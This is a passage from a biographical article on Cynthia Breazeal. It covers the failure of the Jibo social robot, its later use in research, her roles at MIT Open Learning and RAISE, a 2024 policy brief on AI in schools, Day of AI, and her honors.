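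Jibo didn't find a buyer who would keep the business going. In November, Crowe (2018) reported in *Social robot maker Jibo sells off assets* that the investment firm SQN Venture Partners had acquired the company's patents and other intellectual property. The Robot Report later dated this purchase to June 2018, but that was probably when SQN, as a lender, took a claim on the assets as security. Jibo's last president said the company had filed to withdraw its Massachusetts registration because it had sold its assets. The state approved the withdrawal on November 14.

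The robots kept working while the servers were still running. In March 2019, some of them played a farewell message telling owners that the servers would soon be shut down. In a video described by Tangermann, one robot said, "I've really enjoyed our time together," then danced. One owner later wrote that server-based speech recognition had stopped, but that his robot still recognized his voice and could dance on command.

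Other owners found their robots' services still working more than a year later. IPS News' *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die* reported that NTT Disruption, part of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, had bought Jibo's assets and was keeping the robots running. The purchase, in March 2020, included three patents covering the robot's software, speech and expressive behavior. A source told The Robot Report that NTT wanted the technology for its own products and probably wouldn't make more robots for consumers. *Jibo is dead (again)* (Bartneck, 2024) reported that NTT Disruption closed in 2023 and Jibo ended with it.

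### Why did it fail?

The long delay hurt Jibo mainly because rival smart speakers became widely available in the meantime. Amazon unveiled the Echo soon after the crowdfunding campaign, but Xconomy still described it as not widely available in January 2015. A Jibo delivered that year for $499 would have met little competition. By late 2017, Google was selling a rival speaker, Apple had announced one, and some speakers cost less than $100. Jibo's engineers had spent those years building both a moving robot and a voice service, while the speaker companies could concentrate on the voice service and already had large businesses to support it.

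Jibo's price made the comparison worse. Hackaday's *Uncertain Future of Orphaned Jibo Robots Presents Opportunities* (2019) noted that Jibo cost as much as a high-end robot vacuum but didn't clean anything. The motors accounted for part of the cost, and a former employee told The Robot Report that the company had considered a cheaper motor system. But reviewers liked Jibo's movements most, and with a much simpler body it would have been closer to an expensive smart speaker.

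A lower price might not have been enough, however, as one of Breazeal's former doctoral students argued in *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, an IEEE Spectrum guest article about three home-robot companies that had closed within a year. Anki failed even though it had reportedly raised more than $180 million and sold a robot for about $250. The article emphasizes how hard it is to keep people interested. These robots could answer one remark at a time but couldn't follow up on an earlier conversation or connect one story with another, so their tricks soon became familiar.

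Owners and reviewers described the same problem. iMore (2018) found that people quickly became fond of Jibo but that their affection faded with each "failed or fumbled interaction". One owner complained online that the robot offered the word of the day every day, with no way to stop it. Jibo had no task comparable to Autom's diet coaching to bring people back. Autom's users already had a reason to use it, and it needed to hold their interest for only a few minutes a day.

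The Robot Report also blames Chinese imitations, which began appearing in late 2016. This explanation is less convincing, because The Robot Report doesn't identify any that took customers from Jibo, and other home-robot companies were failing too. The best explanation is that Jibo was too limited for its price and the delays gave cheaper devices time to become much more useful. The company also had little time to improve the robot after launch. It was cutting staff within weeks of the first public deliveries, which suggests it had spent most of its money before it could learn whether ordinary customers wanted the product.

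### Attachment and what Breazeal learned

Some people did come to care about Jibo. In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*, a Texas woman said that the robot had begun to annoy her and that she and her husband had planned to move it to an empty bedroom. When she heard about the shutdown, she said, "My heart broke." Another owner wrote under Crowe's report that it was like losing a family member, and guessed that this "was the point."

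Turkle had objected to this kind of attachment when the robot went on sale. Nelson reported her warning that Jibo encouraged children to confide in a machine that shared their conversations with others. On its crowdfunding page, the company said that it encrypted personal data and that nobody could turn on the camera or microphone remotely. Those protections address some of the privacy risk, but not Turkle's concern about attachment. Breazeal had argued in 2015 that Jibo would draw people away from flat screens and back toward others in the room.

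Breazeal has said little publicly about the business mistakes. She didn't answer an interview request for HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021). In her Masters of Scale interview, she talked about the emotional response to the closure. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, recalled that her own young son had cried when he learned Jibo would go offline. Breazeal called the company's end "heartbreaking" and said she was shocked to see people still writing, a year or more later, about what the robot had meant to them. She took this as evidence that the design had achieved its social aim.

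She also said that the team had tried to set healthy limits. If someone asked about religion, for example, Jibo would say that it was just a robot and suggest talking to a person. That rule was sensible, but it couldn't protect owners who grew attached to Jibo from the risk that the company might run out of money and turn off the servers. The main lesson Breazeal now draws is that designers of all conversational AI need to decide what a healthy relationship with a machine looks like.

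### Back in the laboratory

Breazeal returned to the Media Lab in 2018, and her group kept using Jibo for research. The robot now had a specific job and people to write material for it, both of which it had lacked as a product. The group has since tried it in homes, in schools and in communities for older adults.

One project put Jibo in the dorm rooms of MIT first-year students as a coach in positive psychology, which uses exercises to strengthen traits such as gratitude and optimism. Breazeal said in the Masters of Scale interview that students with the robot reported better mood and more optimism even as the semester became harder. They also described its presence as "light companionship". She gave no sample size or measure of the improvement, so the size of the benefit is unclear from her account. Moods can also change for many reasons during a semester, and students may rate a robot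 generously when asked by the people who supplied it.

The group was preparing to send robots across the country for a larger study when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and it ran the study while people were isolated at home. In one condition, Jibo behaved like a conventional coach. In another, it acted as a companion that had its own goal of feeling more positive and did the exercises alongside the person. The exercises included thinking of three good things in one's life and expressing gratitude. Breazeal reported that the companion version produced better results, which were still present at a later test.

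That comparison is useful because people in both conditions had a physical robot. If the results hold, they suggest that how a robot relates to someone can affect what the person gains from it. They can't show that a robot works better than a phone app or a human coach. A robot may also be unusually welcome when people can't see their friends. Breazeal again gave no figures for the difference.

More recently, the group has studied whether a robot can help people talk to each other. In March 2025, Huili Chen, Yubin Kim, Kejia Patterson, Breazeal and Hae Won Park published *Social robots as conversational catalysts* in Science Robotics. The paper concerns long-term interaction between people at home, so it addresses the part of Turkle's objection that the group's earlier trials had left open. A robot that encouraged family conversation would be a better answer to her objection than one that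 only kept a child happy.

The wellbeing studies are some evidence that Jibo was useful, but they don't show that the company could have survived. The researchers provided the robots and chose the activities, whereas customers had to pay $899 and find their own reasons to keep using one. A family might benefit from a few weeks of guided exercises and still not want to buy the robot. To know whether the business could work, Breazeal would have needed evidence that people would pay for that benefit and that the income would cover hardware, new material and servers.

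## What has she led at MIT, and what posts and honors does she hold?

On July 1, 2020, two years after Breazeal returned from Jibo, MIT promoted her to full professor and made her an associate director of the Media Lab, a role she shared with Hiroshi Ishii and Andrew Lippman. According to MIT News, she was to develop new research programs and look for new ways to fund the lab. She had recently led the creation of an MIT website with AI activities for schoolchildren, a joint project of the Media Lab, MIT Open Learning and the Schwarzman College of Computing. The same three organizations later set up RAISE.

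MIT Open Learning runs the university's online courses, professional education and research on learning. Breazeal joined it in fall 2021 as senior associate dean and became dean for digital learning on February 1, 2022. The dean works within Open Learning and doesn't run one of MIT's schools. Breazeal succeeded the physicist Krishna Rajagopal, according to *Cynthia Breazeal named next dean for digital learning, effective Feb. 1* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Rajagopal had been dean from 2017 until July 2021, when he began running Open Learning while its vice president, Sanjay Sarma, was on sabbatical.

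### What the dean oversaw

Breazeal had led three of the dean's units since the fall, all of which train companies and professionals. She explained the differences in MIT News' *Cynthia Breazeal named senior associate dean for open learning*. Horizon gives newcomers a self-paced introduction to emerging technologies, xPRO offers more thorough online courses, and Bootcamps are short, intense innovation challenges. The units have to bring in revenue, and MIT News pointed to her experience founding a company as useful preparation. She wanted to combine the units' offerings around particular technologies.

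As dean for digital learning, Breazeal also became responsible for research units. MIT News' *Cynthia Breazeal named dean for digital learning at MIT* lists the Center for Advanced Virtuality, the MIT Integrated Learning Initiative and RAISE, and says the research part of her role emphasized virtual and augmented reality, AI and the science of learning. A biography from Community Jameel, a philanthropic organization, adds the Abdul Latif Jameel World Education Lab and ReACT, MIT's education program for refugees.

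In 2024 another senior associate dean, the historian Christopher Capozzola, rather than Breazeal, ran MIT's best-known free courses. He oversaw OpenCourseWare, MITx and MicroMasters, according to *Christopher Capozzola*, a profile from the MIT alumni club MITCNC.

Sarma, who appointed Breazeal, was the first of three people to lead Open Learning during her time as dean. Eric Grimson then served as interim vice president for two years. On September 1, 2024, Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor of operations research, took over with the new title of vice provost. He was given overall responsibility for Open Learning's products, including xPRO and Horizon (Barnhart, 2024, *Dimitris Bertsimas Appointed Vice Provost for Open Learning*).

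It is hard to tell what Breazeal changed at Open Learning. Barnhart, then MIT's provost, credited Grimson with expanding partnerships and advancing research on AI in education, and didn't mention Breazeal. An undated MIT Media Lab news item links her by name to one project, a pilot that provided customized AI training to people with varied backgrounds. Her leadership is much clearer at RAISE, which she was already directing when she became dean.

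### RAISE and learning by making

MIT launched RAISE, short for Responsible AI for Social Empowerment and Education, in May 2021. Breazeal directs it, and MIT RAISE lists two other founding faculty members, Hal Abelson and Eric Klopfer, as co-directors. Abelson is a computer scientist who founded App Inventor, a tool that lets beginners build phone apps. Klopfer runs MIT's teacher education program. The staff includes curriculum designers, App Inventor programmers and a person who leads work on Jibo as a research platform, so her robotics and education projects overlap.

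RAISE aims to teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use, question and create with AI. It has students make things with AI and think about how to design them responsibly. For example, a class might train a program to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. If the students took all their dog photos outdoors, the program may learn to look for grass and label a dog on a sofa as a cat. The students can work out what went wrong and fix it by adding photos of dogs indoors. They learn that an AI system depends on its training examples and see why a system trained mostly on one group of people might fail for others.

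The initiative also runs FutureMakers, a six-week summer program, and Day of AI, which supplies lessons to schools.

### The 2024 policy brief

Breazeal, Abelson and Klopfer also wrote a policy brief with three colleagues on what they thought the US government should do about AI in schools, *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI* (DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, 2024). Demers pointed out in *What you need to know about AI in the classroom* that schools had been using AI for years before ChatGPT, for jobs such as planning bus routes and deciding who could take honors classes. But the federal government had given them little guidance.

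States and school districts control most of American schooling, and DiPaola and colleagues wanted to leave the final decisions to them. But they argued for a larger federal role because many districts can't test AI systems themselves, and it makes little sense for each district to try if a few national companies supply most of the systems. They asked the federal government to fund research, set technical standards, help poorer districts buy AI systems, advise schools on using them, and support AI literacy.

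They thought auditing was one of the hardest and most important parts of this plan. Someone other than the developer or seller would have to check whether a system was accurate, fair and private. To illustrate the privacy check, they described an AI tutor that records everything a child does with it in order to teach better, and a company that then sells those records to a toy advertiser. An audit that looked only at the tutor's teaching would miss the sale.

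The strictest option for enforcing audits was to bar any state or district that receives federal money from buying unaudited AI. The most lenient was for the government to pay for audits after schools had started using a system. DiPaola and colleagues warned that another option, withholding money from districts whose unaudited systems went wrong, might lead schools to hide problems. They called for some federal minimum but did not choose among the options.

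Their classroom advice was more specific:

- Schools shouldn't ban AI broadly, and teachers should state when students may use it for an assignment.
- Children up to third grade shouldn't use it in ways that interfere with learning to read and write.
- Teachers shouldn't rely on software that claims to detect AI-written work, because it too often accuses students who wrote the work themselves.
- Districts that receive grants for AI could have to keep their teaching staff at the same size while the grant lasts.

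The rule for young children allows storytelling robots like Tega, as long as the child still does the reading and writing. The distinction is sensible, though a teacher may find it difficult to apply to a chatbot that can both explain a sentence and write one.

DiPaola and colleagues wanted schools to teach AI literacy in many classes, discussing generative AI in art and AI's effects on society in civics. They contrasted North Carolina, which already recommended this, with West Virginia, which treated AI literacy as part of computer science and technical courses. To reduce such differences, they proposed that the federal Department of Education update the Common Core standards. This is one of the weaker proposals, because the department doesn't control those standards, which the states created and adopted.

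DiPaola and colleagues also had a stake in some of their brief's recommendations. They asked for federal grants to develop AI literacy lessons and train teachers, which is what RAISE does, and they cited Day of AI as a model of learning by making. One of their examples of AI's promise was a robot reading partner from Breazeal's group. The proposals may still be good, but someone deciding where to spend the money would want evidence from outside RAISE too. DiPaola and colleagues acknowledged the larger gap in the evidence, writing that there was little systematic research at scale on how and when students learn better with AI.

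### Day of AI

Day of AI provides free lessons, assessments and teacher training, and anyone can use its materials. In August 2026, it launched a curriculum with separate lessons for each grade from preschool to the end of high school. It has regional programs in places including Australia, Latvia and Rwanda. It brought students from all 50 states to the Edward M. Kennedy Institute to write recommendations on AI in education, which they called the STUDENT FIRST Act. In October, it announced a national tour to present students' views.

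Published counts of the program's students differ. Breazeal's MIT Media Lab profile lists more than a million students in 170 countries, while Day of AI was advertising more than five million students by October 2026. The gap could reflect fast growth, an old figure on the profile or a different way of counting. CSEdWeek, which promotes computer science education, credits the program with training more than 75,000 teachers.

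None of these totals measures learning. A student who attended one lesson may count the same as one who spent a year on the subject. Day of AI also reports that 93 percent of teachers rated its materials good or excellent, which is encouraging, since teachers are unlikely to keep using lessons they dislike. But teachers can like a lesson that doesn't correct students' misunderstandings. To find out whether students learned, researchers would need to test them before and after the lessons and compare them with similar students who hadn't taken the lessons. DiPaola and colleagues asked for measures of this general kind when they urged the government to track how AI in the classroom affects learning and skills.

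### Her posts in late 2026

Breazeal is a professor at the Media Lab, head of the Personal Robots Group and director of RAISE. A 2026 conference biography from AI Education Exchange lists these three roles but not the deanship.

She had probably stopped being dean by May 2026. *RAISE director Cynthia Breazeal named by TIME* (2025), published by her own initiative, MIT RAISE, on August 28, 2025, still called her dean. On May 1, 2026, the Boston Global Forum, a policy organization, called her "Former Dean" in a profile for a conference at Harvard. The profile is careless enough to give the wrong year for her book. But much of its wording closely follows her standard MIT biography, which calls her the current dean, so the change to "Former Dean" seems deliberate and is therefore more believable.

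The evidence on the other side is weak. Her Media Lab profile still listed her as dean in September 2026, as did the MIT Media Lab's *Biography* in August, but universities often leave such pages unchanged for years. The *Biography* doesn't even mention her fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which the profile includes. A November 2026 staff list from MIT Open Learning omits Breazeal, but it also omits Bertsimas, so her absence means little.

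If she did leave, it was most likely between late August 2025 and the start of May 2026. The exact date, the reason and any successor's name are unclear. The office seems to have continued, since MIT's July 2026 organization chart, *Vice Provost for Open Learning*, still shows an Office of Digital Learning that includes RAISE, Horizon and most of the other units she had overseen, though it doesn't name the person in charge.

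She has probably also stopped being associate director of the Media Lab. Her 2025 biography for the SXSW festival gave her that title, and the RAISE staff page still did in September 2026. But in May 2026 MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Leadership* named Ishii as an associate director and didn't include Breazeal among the directors or in the alphabetical list that followed. The lab's page is more likely than RAISE's to be right about the lab's leadership.

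The Media Lab profile also lists her as Benesse Professor of Research in Education. Benesse is a Japanese education company. In August 2026, the MIT course catalog page *Program in Media Arts and Sciences* listed her only as a professor of media arts and sciences, although it gave the named chairs of several colleagues. She may have received the chair too recently for the catalog to include it, but the appointment date is unclear.

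### Honors

Breazeal's honors differ a great deal in what they involve. Some come from scientific societies and others from magazines.

| Honor | Year | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| **Fellowships** | | |
| AAAI Fellow | 2019 or 2020 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
| AAAS Fellow | Probably 2024 | American Association for the Advancement of Science |
| **Prizes and lectures** | | |
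| Gilbreth Lecture | 2008 | National Academy of Engineering |
| George R. Stibitz award | 2014 | A computer museum in Montana |
| Robotics Medal | 2024 | MassRobotics |
| **Lists** | | |
| TR100 | 2003 | MIT Technology Review |
| Most Promising Women Entrepreneurs | 2014 | Fortune |
| Women to Watch | 2015 | Entrepreneur |
| 50 Over 50 | 2023 | Forbes |
| TIME100 AI | 2025 | Time |
| America 250 AI Pioneers | 2026 | Boston Global Forum |

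The two fellowships are the strongest evidence of her standing among other researchers. She became an AAAI fellow in 2019 according to MIT News, or in 2020 according to some biographies. According to an undated Media Lab news item, an organization recognized her for "distinguished contributions in the field of artificial intelligence education", which probably refers to the AAAS fellowship. If so, a major scientific society has honored her for her work on education and not only for her robots. She is also a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, a grade below fellow that experienced engineers can apply for.

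The Gilbreth Lecture recognizes promising younger engineers and is separate from election to the National Academy of Engineering. The Stibitz award is less well documented than the others and does not appear in her MIT biographies.

The Robotics Medal came with $50,000 and sponsorship from Amazon Robotics. Wessling (2024) reported that MassRobotics, a Massachusetts robotics organization, chose Breazeal for her work in social robotics and human-robot interaction. Breazeal recalled that people in the industry had once questioned the point of "having a robot that could smile", and she saw the medal as a sign that the rest of robotics now took the field seriously. She also said that women in robotics seldom get invited to give keynote talks, and that she wanted to use the award to draw attention to them.

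Editors and conference organizers choose people for lists partly because they are in the news, so the lists reflect Breazeal's public profile more than her research. Fortune and Entrepreneur both picked her while she was promoting Jibo, before the company had delivered any robots. MIT owns Technology Review, so its TR100 list is less independent than it looks in an MIT biography. Time put her in the "Thinkers" category of its 2025 AI list, which the Media Lab wrongly called the first such list. The Boston Global Forum profile that named her one of fifty pioneers also described her as a former dean.

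Her MIT biographies overstate some of her honors. They list Time's Best Inventions among her own awards, although the magazine was honoring Jibo. They also mention the National Design Awards in a sentence about design awards she has received, but MIT News reported that she was a finalist in 2003.
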